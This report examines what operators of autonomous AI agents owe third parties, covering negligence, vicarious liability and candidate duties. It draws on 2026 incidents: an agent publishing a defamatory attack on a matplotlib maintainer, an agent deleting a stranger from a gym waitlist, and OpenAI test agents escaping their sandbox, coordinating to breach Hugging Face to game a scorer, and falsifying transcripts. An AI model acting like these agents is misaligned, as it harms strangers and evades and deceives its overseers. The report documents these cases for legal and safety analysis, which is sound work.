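# What operators owe third parties when their autonomous agents act in shared spaces

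## Operators, third parties and the duties in question

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in the world towards a goal, with little step-by-step direction from a person. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes an early commercial agent that ordered groceries, reserved restaurant tables and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser. Agents now also post, edit and write code, and they do much of this in shared spaces, which are online places that many people and their programs use and no single user controls.

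Suppose a shop lawfully uses an agent to monitor other companies' prices, but someone has misconfigured the agent, and it sends so many requests to one company's computers that the service there slows to a halt. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives a misconfigured price monitor of this kind as an example of unintended harm. The company can see the traffic in its logs but can't use them to trace it to the shop. The harm can also fall on an individual. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place. Neither the company nor the gym customer had any agreement with the person whose agent harmed them, and lawyers, economists and engineers disagree about what that person owes them.

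### Four parties

The operator is the person or organisation that sets an AI agent running and can instruct, change or stop it. Legal writers often call this party the "user" or "deployer". The developer made the model or the agent software that the operator uses. The host runs the shared space, such as a website, code repository, wiki or marketplace. A third party is anyone, including the owner of another agent, who is affected by the agent but has no contract with its operator about it.

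One party can fill two of these roles. The company with the overloaded service is a host, and it is also a third party because it has no contract with the shop. Agents can burden hosts even without a serious incident. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which argues for wide access for agents, concedes that their traffic can add server costs, make abuse harder to detect and degrade service. Hosts can also contribute to harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats a platform's choice to let agents interact without restriction or moderation as a safety decision, open to the same legal scrutiny as a developer's choice to leave out content filters.

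### Why contract settles little between strangers

A developer and an operator usually have a contract, even if it is only a page of click-through terms. According to *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), such terms, whether commercial or open-source, make the end user responsible for safe use and leave the provider responsible for little beyond serious bugs. The terms matter a good deal to the shop but mean almost nothing to the company with the overloaded service, which was not a party to them. A contract allocates risk between its parties, so a third party's remedy, if there is one, lies in the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes this point about contracts for multi-agent systems, where the agents' collective behaviour can cause harm that no contract covers.

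Some people whom an agent affects do have a contract with its operator. If the agent places an order within the scope of its task, the order binds the operator, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and the seller can sue on it. The operator may have accepted a host's terms of use when opening an account. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent told to reduce cancellations, which learns that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment; its targets are presumably the operator's own customers. The price monitor is a clearer example of an agent affecting third parties, because its operator has no contract with them. Where there is no contract, the law of negligence often determines who bears the loss, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains.

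### Tort in plain words

Negligence is part of tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property. Tort law compensates the injured, deters harmful conduct and sometimes punishes it. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a person or company owes a general duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract.

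A person is liable in negligence when they owe someone reasonable care, fail to take it, and so cause them harm. The injured person must normally prove a duty, a breach, causation and an injury that the law recognises.

Duty is the obligation to take care towards the person harmed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) uses the English test from the 1932 case Donoghue, under which people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", the people their actions closely affect. If a shop sends an agent to a distant company's servers, it is arguable whether the company counts as the shop's neighbour, though the shop did choose to send the agent there.

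Breach is a failure to act as a reasonably prudent person would. Courts draw that standard from industry practice, research and official guidance, according to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents. If careful operators routinely cap the number of requests an agent may send, a court is likely to find an operator that set no cap in breach. If no such practice exists yet, the injured party will find breach harder to prove.

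In the American account, causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough for the law to count it. The "but for" test can be hard to apply to agents, since fifty of them might overload a server that could have coped with any one of them. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that English courts may instead ask whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage.

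Foreseeability means that a reasonable person could have anticipated the type of harm that occurred. It helps decide whether a duty exists and how far liability reaches. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* regards it as the main obstacle to holding users of agents liable in negligence, but accepts that some of an agent's steps are plainly foreseeable. For example, an agent told to send an email will write the text and send it, so the user might well be liable if the message is defamatory. Harm also becomes easier to foresee as the dangers become common knowledge. Official warnings, such as the one from the Australian Signals Directorate, make it harder for later operators to argue that they could not have anticipated the harm.

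The last element, a recognised injury, may defeat more claims against operators than the other three. Courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for pure economic loss, such as lost revenue without any injury or damage to property, and much of the harm agents can do to strangers online is purely economic. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that courts should widen the duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when an AI model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. That would help someone an agent had defrauded, but it might do little for a company whose service an agent had only slowed.

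Strict liability makes a defendant liable for harm regardless of how much care they took. Courts and legislatures have mostly limited it to abnormally dangerous activities and defective products. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, a core dispute is whether companies should be strictly liable for their agents or liable only when they neglected reasonable precautions.

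Vicarious liability is liability, without fault, for a wrong that someone else committed. The standard example is an employer who must pay when an employee carelessly causes a crash while driving on company business. Employers are not normally vicariously liable for what employees do outside the scope of their work.

### An AI agent is a thing in law

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for technology, published Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group behind it, the statement's position is that AI is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for the acts of an AI system itself. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee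 who misuses one. Some lawyers want to change the rule for AI agents, while others oppose a change.

An AI agent is not a legal agent, which is a person who acts on another's behalf and under that other's control. The American definition that Kolt cites requires both sides to be persons and to assent to the relationship. An AI agent also cannot owe duties to anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that any duty must be assigned to someone who can bear it, possibly the deployer.

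*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents* makes the agent itself, as a proxy for its designer's intent, responsible for cleaning up any mess that involves third parties. That may be a sensible specification for software, but it gives an injured stranger nobody to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) goes further and proposes ways to hold some AI agents themselves accountable, such as those that outlive their owners or whose controllers hide behind shell companies. The proposal addresses a real difficulty, but it would require new law, and it is strongest where no operator can be found.

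Harm to somebody else's AI agent is therefore harm to its owner. If one agent persuades another to pay twice for the same goods, the second agent's owner loses money. If it corrupts the other agent's stored files, the owner loses data. The law on property is less certain. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes legal authority on digital assets as divided, and what an owner can recover from a stranger who takes or withholds such an asset may depend on how courts resolve that division.

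### Six candidate duties

Proposals for what operators owe third parties come down to six duties. Present law does not clearly impose any of them on every operator.

1. To say who runs the agent. Chocron and colleagues explain why strangers need this: the victim sees the harm, the company that hosts the model sees which account made the calls, and neither can connect the two alone. Finding the operator behind an agent's action is called tracing, and an operator whom nobody can trace can ignore the other five duties at no cost.
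2. To limit what the agent can do. The means include narrow permissions, caps on spending or requests, and a person's approval before any step that the agent cannot undo. Chocron and colleagues name overbroad objectives, faulty stopping conditions and misconfigured tools as sources of accidental harm. The Australian Signals Directorate advises individuals to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to avoid giving them broad access.
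3. To watch it. The same agency recommends that a person review and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where it deals with outside services or other users. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring will be effective for agents that work at superhuman speed and scale.
4. To stop it when told of harm. This takes a channel through which a stranger can complain and a switch that works. After such a complaint, an operator who lets the agent carry on can hardly call the harm unforeseeable.
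5. To keep records and report. Interface recommends mandatory logs of agents' decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the record of what an agent did as the evidence for whether its deployer had control. Reporting means passing the relevant part to the victim, the host or an authority.
6. To repair the harm. Sometimes that means restoring a booking or correcting a false statement, and sometimes it means money. The assistant in the gym case could not reverse what it had done, so any repair fell to people. Interface suggests insurance that pays the victim promptly, after which the insurer recovers the cost from whoever was responsible.

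In negligence, the first five duties may form part of reasonable care, and the operator has to repair the harm only if it failed to take such care and the other elements of negligence are present. Under strict liability, the operator would have to repair the harm even if it had performed all five duties perfectly. The duties don't have to rest on the operator alone, since developers can build limits into their software and a host can turn an agent away.

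### What the law requires, what is fair and what reduces harm

People often conflate three questions about these duties: what the law now requires, what would be fair, and what would reduce harm. The answers can differ widely, as the price monitor example shows. If the overloaded company lost a day's sales but nothing broke, a court might reject its claim as pure economic loss. Many people would still think it fair for the shop to pay, since the shop wanted the prices and chose to send the agent. And the developer may be able to prevent a repeat most cheaply, by shipping the software with a request limit switched on.

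The statement by Lavy and colleagues covers only existing law and, as Whittaker stresses, does not propose reform. In the United States, even existing law is unsettled. Tort law is mostly state law, and courts often follow the restatements published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. In June 2026, the institute was still discussing a draft of its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*.

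Interface's proposal mixes the other two questions. It would shift liability from user to developer as an agent's autonomy rises, on the model of British law for self-driving vehicles. One reason given is that it's unfair to blame a user who lacks effective control. Another is that developers will build better controls if they bear the cost. A reader can accept the fairness argument but doubt the one about incentives.

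A liability rule can also improve prevention without improving repair, or the reverse. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary tort liability with immunity for companies that adopt safeguards such as outside audits, and with no-fault schemes that compensate victims quickly. Immunity may lead to more prevention, but it takes away the injured third party's claim. A no-fault fund compensates victims reliably, but it gives a careless operator little reason to change unless contributions depend on each operator's record.

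The available evidence covers some of the three questions better than others. Legal analysis and court cases address the first, though Whittaker notes that very few disputes over AI liability have reached the courts, so much of the analysis is prediction by analogy with employees, products and older kinds of software. Incident reports show what kinds of harm occur and whether victims found the operator. They can't show how often harm occurs, because nobody counts the errands that went well. Their quality also varies. For example, the OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has a summary marked as AI-generated.

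The record of rules on spam, robocalls and ticket bots is especially useful for learning how to reduce harm, because legislators imposed duties on people who run automated systems and the results are visible. Economic models can be used to predict how much care each party would take under a given liability rule, based on assumptions about who can pay and whom victims can find. Experiments in artificial settings can isolate a cause, such as the effect of delegation on a person's honesty, more cleanly than field studies of real shared spaces usually can. Data cannot settle what is fair, but they can undermine a factual premise in an argument about fairness, such as the claim that operators could not have foreseen the harm.

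Designs for agent identifiers and registries test whether the duty to say who runs an agent is practical. In Chocron and colleagues' method, an authorised body plants distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asks the company that hosts the model to search its logs for that content. The method works only for agents that call a model on someone else's servers, so it cannot identify an operator who runs the model on their own machines.

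## Incident reports: agents that harmed strangers

Three incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to trace from the operator's instructions to whatever repair the victim got. The operators were an anonymous experimenter, a man who wanted a place in a Pilates class, and OpenAI, which was testing its own agents. There is some doubt about the experimenter's intentions, but nothing suggests that the other two set out to hurt a stranger.

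### MJ Rathbun and the matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, and the agent published an attack on him. Most of the public record consists of posts on his blog, The Shamblog: *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and its sequels, one of which quotes the operator at length.

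The operator ran the agent with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools and accounts so that it can work unattended. The agent had its own virtual machine and accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator described this as a social experiment to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent was told to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and blog frequently about its work. The blog saved the operator from reading messages, but nobody read the posts before the agent published them.

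After that the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the usual reply was "you respond, dont ask me". The rest of its guidance came from a personality file, which an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session. This one told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God" and that it should have strong opinions and not let humans or other AI intimidate it. The file's only real rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". Shambaugh found the file strikingly ordinary. It had none of the elaborate trick prompts that people normally need to get a model past its safety training.

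Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from GitHub, the site where it submitted its code. It had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. Eight hours in, it published a post of about 1,100 words about Shambaugh. The post contained obvious factual errors, and he considers it defamatory. The agent then linked to the post from the discussion of the rejected code. Before the 59 hours ended, it posted an apology but left the attack online.

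Shambaugh was the direct victim. His reputation was at stake, and he spent hours that day writing a public reply. He thinks he was unusually well prepared. He recognised the author as an AI agent, so he didn't have to worry that an obsessive person might come after him, and he had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files and frozen his credit reports. He wrote that his reply had worked "for now", but he doubted that the next thousand people would be ready.

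The news site Ars Technica's coverage of the story harmed Shambaugh again, because its reporter used an AI tool that made up quotations from him. The site admitted the error and the reporter apologised. According to the Shamblog, Ars Technica came under pressure to correct the record because readers knew whom to hold responsible, whereas nobody knew whom to hold responsible for MJ Rathbun.

Nobody traced the operator. The GitHub data showed when the agent was working but not who ran it, which an agent identifier might have revealed. So Shambaugh published an appeal asking everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. He offered anonymity and suggested a way to prove control of the agent's accounts. Six days after the attack, the operator came forward, still anonymous. Shambaugh noticed clues to the person's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want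 to start a witch hunt.

The agent ran throughout those six days and kept submitting code to other projects. The operator knew something had gone wrong because the agent had passed on the negative reactions, but told it only that it "should act more professional". This response is hard to excuse, whatever one thinks of the set-up. An operator who hears that people are objecting to a post has good reason to read it, and this one could have taken it down in a minute. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and activity on its GitHub account stopped. He asked GitHub to preserve the account as a record.

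As repair, Shambaugh received what he considered a half-hearted apology from the operator, an apology from the agent, and a copy of the personality file. He had already done the useful part himself by replying publicly.

It is still uncertain how much of this the operator intended. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent and a person wrote it or prompted a chatbot by hand. The speed and volume of the work support the first explanation, as do comments from the agent's account indicating that corrective guidance came only afterwards. The punctuation also fits, since the operator's post has curly apostrophes and the agent's posts have straight ones. But the operator is unverifiable, had a motive to play down their part, and could have sent the agent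 messages at any point in the 59 hours. For the 5% case, Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social site for AI agents.

These estimates come from the victim alone. He had more reason than anyone to blame the operator, but he still thought the operator probably had not ordered the attack.

The 75% covers two possibilities with different implications for fault. The operator may have written the combative lines in the personality file, which made a quarrel with a maintainer fairly predictable. Or the agent may have written them, since OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to revise it, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about not standing down appeared. In that case, the operator's lapse was letting the agent rewrite its own instructions without ever checking them. Spelling mistakes in some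 lines suggest a human author, and Shambaugh suspects that the operator and the agent each wrote part of the file. In either case, requiring approval before publication would have given the operator a chance to stop the attack.

### The gym waitlist in Melbourne

ABC News Australia first reported the gym booking on 10 August 2026. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells the story in detail, and a BBC report reprinted as Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* names the operator as Andrew Bird, who runs a company that makes documents with AI. The AI Incident Database's *Andrew Bird* page dates the events to 30 April.

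Bird ran OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and gave it instructions over WhatsApp. The agent already handled his email, calendar and restaurant bookings, and he wanted it to get him into a Pilates class that was often full. It booked him in and reported that it could reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Bird was fourth on the waitlist for an upcoming class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

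The agent replied that it had cancelled the first person's place on the list as a test, and that Bird had moved up from fourth to third. The booking software had not checked whether the person cancelling a place held it.

Accounts differ on the order of events, which affects how far Bird was to blame. According to The Next Web, ABC reported that the cancellation came before Bird asked for anything. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the agent removed the stranger after Bird's request. Florian Roth, a security researcher, held Bird partly to blame because he had asked for something that no legitimate feature of the system offered. That criticism is fair if the request came first. Moving from fourth to first in a queue puts three people further back, so Bird was asking about something that would disadvantage strangers, even if he never imagined a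 cancellation. If the agent acted first, Bird had asked only for a gym class, and his mistake was to let an agent experiment on a live system.

The person who lost their place is known publicly only by the user number that the agent gave Bird. Bird told the agent to put them back, but it couldn't. The software had let the agent remove a stranger without checking its permissions, but it did check them for making a booking or joining a waitlist. The customer would have had to rejoin at the back.

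That customer had almost no chance of finding Bird. The public knows about the case because Bird wrote a blog post about it and later spoke to ABC. He has since deleted the post without explaining why, and he declined an interview with the BBC.

Also, a single request had done the damage before Bird heard of it, so a complaints channel and an off switch would not have helped. A rule that the agent must ask before doing anything irreversible might have helped, and Graham Barlow of TechRadar says he now adds such a rule to every prompt he gives an agent.

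Bird tried to get the flaw fixed by having the agent draft an email about it to the gym's software provider, which he approved. But nobody seems to have contacted the person who lost the place. Bird told ABC that the incident was not the end of the world, but was a warning to use the technology responsibly. The loss was small, but that doesn't explain the lack of notice, since the provider had the customer's user number in its system and could presumably have sent a note easily.

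The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) commented the day after the story appeared. It treated the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. It warned that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make this more likely. The agency advised hosts as well as users. It said hosts should expect AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses at speed and scale, and developers of online services should scan their software for flaws and authenticate the people who use it.

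The agency identified steps for both sides to take, which seems right. One more check in the booking software or one approval step in Bird's set-up would have prevented the harm. Only the customer could have done nothing to prevent it. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC that the designer of the agent software and the developer of the model might also be liable.

### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

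In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. OpenAI was both the developer of the models and the operator of the agents.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant each agent to work in isolation. The instructions included hacking, but only of an assigned target inside the test. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity to be highly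 persistent.

OpenAI also had a monitoring system that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The company now believes its current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That claim deserves some caution because OpenAI is judging its own product, but it is closer to an admission than to praise, since the company was already using such monitors elsewhere.

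The agents left their test environment and reached the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The scorer was simpler than the agents assumed, and the attack did not improve their scores.

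According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to access the company's systems. The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognized the problem. One noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then weighed that against the goal of solving the task. Others declined to take part.

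According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company, as the victim, had to close the flaws, rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and go to the police. It also had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial AI models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so the staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines.

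The agents also affected strangers elsewhere. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account as a relay and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents had attacked it or which model they ran on. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them, but it had already cancelled two. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail. Hugging Face's investigation had found the address of an OpenAI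 server, and the two companies realised that they were probably looking at the same incident.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That is accurate about the alert, but the connection to Hugging Face depended on evidence that the victim had gathered. Without that evidence, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn whom its agents had harmed.

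OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They fixed the problems they could see, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July response did not know about the agents' messages or grasp their significance. The company was at least partly monitoring its agents, but the people who saw the warning signs either could not or did not stop the run.

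Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its own systems. Many of the agents had already gone silent early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI was still running the tests for several days after Hugging Face ended the intrusion. It began stopping them on 19 July, blocked them all the next day, and on 25 July ended all use of the research model behind most of the attack.

To help repair the harm, OpenAI joined the forensic investigation, gave Hugging Face's defenders access to a restricted security programme, and reported the software flaws to the vendor. The five actions it listed on 21 July did not include a payment. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

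### Wikimedia and other sites

On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found earlier activity by agents it believed were OpenAI's. Wikipedia lets bots edit if their owners disclose them and the community of editors approves. According to Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026), these agents were neither disclosed nor approved. In some of their edits, they tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Other agents tried to do the same with a public note-taking tool and failed. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that general readers could not see the edited pages and that the foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

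The agents' traffic may have done more harm. They sent millions of automated requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that lets researchers and programmers search Wikidata, Wikipedia's database of facts. In May that service had a partial outage. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) cites Wikimedia's incident log, which records that half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. The foundation said only that the agents "may have contributed", so it is unclear whether the outage would have happened without them. The foundation's donor-funded staff also had to find out for themselves who was responsible.

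Fortune (2026) describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacking a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. According to California's complaint, as summarised in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The company has also warned dozens of organisations that agents entered their systems, and the state alleges that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

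All these victims were people or organisations. Harm to another person's agent is much harder to document, and the nearest case comes from the Hugging Face incident. A customer of the cloud platform Modal was running an application that tested the hacking skills of AI agents. One of OpenAI's agents took control of the application, searched it for answers that an earlier agent might have left, found none, and used it as a base for the later attack. Modal has confirmed that its platform was not compromised. Losing control of a tool for testing agents is not quite the same as having one's own agent misled or damaged.

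One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another OpenAI agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this for permission and carried on. An agent that so readily accepts orders from another of its operator's agents might also accept them from a different operator's agent.

### What case reports leave open

| | MJ Rathbun | Gym waitlist | Hugging Face |
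|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator asked for | Bug fixes and frequent blog posts | A class, and a higher place in a queue | Solutions to hacking tests |
| Harm to strangers | A published attack on one person | A lost place on a waitlist | Stolen data and credentials, days of repair work |
| How the operator became known | Came forward anonymously after six days | Told the story himself | Compared evidence with the victim |
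| What ended the harm | The victim's appeal and shutdown request | Nothing, as it was over at once | The victim's own defences |
| Repair | A half-hearted apology | A report of the flaw, nothing for the customer | Help with the investigation and with defences |

These cases became public for reasons that have little to do with how typical they are. Shambaugh understood agents and could write, Bird volunteered his story, and Hugging Face had the staff and tools to detect an intrusion. A victim without such advantages may never learn that an agent was involved, and the gym customer probably still doesn't know. Wikimedia found the agents' traces only because OpenAI's disclosures prompted it to look, months after the outage. Public reports must therefore miss much harm, and they probably overrepresent dramatic incidents.

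The available counts don't show how often agents harm outsiders. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from the major developers. That total includes agents that faked results or broke out of tests, so many of the incidents may not have hurt any outsider. The figure of more than 80 in California's complaint covers only one company's tests. The Next Web cites something like a rate from Britain's AI Security Institute, 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs. But testers choose tasks likely to provoke trouble, and few people give their agents similar tasks.

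It is also unclear how far to believe the operators. MJ Rathbun's operator is anonymous and supplied no logs. The agent posted a copy of its personality file that matches the operator's copy but lacks the last lines. Much of the gym story comes from Bird and from the messages his agent sent him.

OpenAI published far more than either of them and let outsiders investigate, which counts in its favour, but it also set the limits of their inquiry. METR's investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning signs in May, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments, worth about $400,000. It did not check OpenAI's own report. METR's investigators also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected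 some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

Later disclosures are more troubling. On 28 July OpenAI stated that its review so far had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion. That may have been true, but the public did not yet know about the German wiki incident. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not address the allegation about executives.

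Even an honest operator may hold unreliable records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. The falsifications were small, but they mean that an operator's logs may not accurately show what its agent did, which makes records outside the operator's control more valuable. Shambaugh had GitHub's activity data, and Hugging Face had its own logs. The gym's software provider may hold an equivalent record, but it told ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters.

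## Legal analysis: answering for an agent as for an employee

If a human employee had written the attack on Scott Shambaugh, or removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to please the boss, the victim could have sued the employer without proving that the employer did anything wrong. Many lawyers want a similar rule for AI agents. But the rule for employers requires that a person did something wrong, and an AI agent is not a person. Comparing agents with employees could also give operators an excuse they don't have today.

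### How an employer comes to answer for an employee

American lawyers call the rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It appears in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law on acting for others. As worded in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, the rule requires a claimant to show that there was an employment relationship, that the employee committed a tort, and that the employee did so as part of the job.

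The employer's liability depends on the employee's. If a delivery driver took every care and hit someone anyway, the driver committed no tort, so the employer isn't liable either. Likewise, if courts won't compensate a certain kind of loss, such as lost sales without damage to property, suing the employer instead of the driver doesn't help.

Whether someone is an employee depends largely on control. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that courts look at the contract and how much control the hiring party exercised, and that hiring an independent contractor does not trigger vicarious liability. A shop pays for crashes caused by its own drivers but normally not for those caused by a courier firm's drivers, because the firm decides how to make the deliveries.

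Benefiting from someone's work does not by itself make a person liable for it. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes Batzel v. Smith, in which a woman sued over an online message alleging that she owned looted paintings. One defendant had paid $8,000 to sponsor the website. The judges disagreed about other issues, but all held that the sponsor was not vicariously liable, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the site published.

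Lawyers test an act's link to the job by distinguishing a detour from a frolic. If a driver goes two streets out of the way for a sandwich, that is a detour, and the employer is still liable for a crash. Taking the van to another city to see a friend is a frolic, for which the employer is not liable. Under the Restatement's fuller definition, an act falls outside the job when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Disobedience alone doesn't take an act outside the job, so an employer who forbids speeding is still liable if a driver crashes while speeding to finish the round.

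Lawyers usually offer four justifications for making a blameless employer pay. The employer controls the work and can make it safer. It takes the profits, so it should bear the losses. It can usually pay, while the employee often can't. And it can spread the cost over its customers or through insurance, so one victim doesn't bear it all. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, takes two of these from Harold Laski, a political theorist who argued in 1916 that employers who could disregard their servants' torts would escape society's most valuable check on conduct. He also thought that placing the loss on the employer disturbed society least.

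### Testing the steps on an AI agent

Control is the easiest step to satisfy. An operator chooses an agent's tools and accounts, writes its instructions and can switch it off, which is more power than most employers have over their staff. MJ Rathbun's operator used little of that power, but a right to control counts even when unused. An operator who can rewrite the agent's instructions at any moment has a weak argument that working with so little direction makes the agent more like a contractor. The argument is stronger for an operator who rents a finished agent from a company that decides how the agent works, because then the company itself looks like the contractor.

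Scope of employment is harder, since the usual test depends on what the employee meant to achieve. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) think courts can handle this without deciding whether a machine has a mind. Courts already infer intent from behaviour, and attribute it to companies, when they need it to allocate blame. A judge could infer an agent's purpose from its instructions and actions.

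Where an agent has drifted from its task on its own, *Acting with AI* (2026) would apply the traditional distinction between detour and frolic, together with strict liability for defective products. The risk for victims is that a court could call an agent's strange behaviour a frolic. The operator would then owe nothing as an employer, even though such behaviour is the hardest for third parties to guard against, and the victim would have to pursue the developer.

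The main obstacle, though, is that an AI agent has no legal duties, so it commits no wrong for its operator to answer for. When an employee libels someone, the employee breaches their own duty, and the employer answers for that breach.

A program is not a person, and DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. In a textbook on agency law, Kleinberger (2011) likewise writes that machines and computer programs cannot be legal agents, even when they act as intermediaries. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached a similar conclusion for English law. Some American statutes on electronic contracts use the term "electronic agent", but the official commentary on one of them describes such a program as a tool.

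Under the instrument view, operators are not vicariously liable, but they also cannot use the frolic excuse. DeMott writes that a malfunctioning program is not like an employee on a frolic, even if it fails in ways that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. The user is in the same position as the owner of any other faulty machine, who is usually liable to a stranger only if the owner was careless.

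DeMott wrote about programs that made transactions within constraints set in their code. The comparison to a fax machine now sounds dated, since an agent that can revise its own personality file has little in common with one. The legal point is harder to dismiss, because it rests on personhood, which a program does not acquire by becoming more capable.

### Ways round the missing wrongdoer

In 2019 the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group set up by the European Commission, proposed extending the employer's rule to machines by analogy. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, calls this principle functional equivalence. Someone who uses autonomous technology in the way they might have used a human helper should be liable to the same extent as they would be for the human. In the group's example, a hospital takes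 every possible precaution with a surgical robot, but the robot malfunctions unforeseeably and injures a patient. The group would hold the hospital liable, because otherwise anyone could avoid liability by replacing staff with machines.

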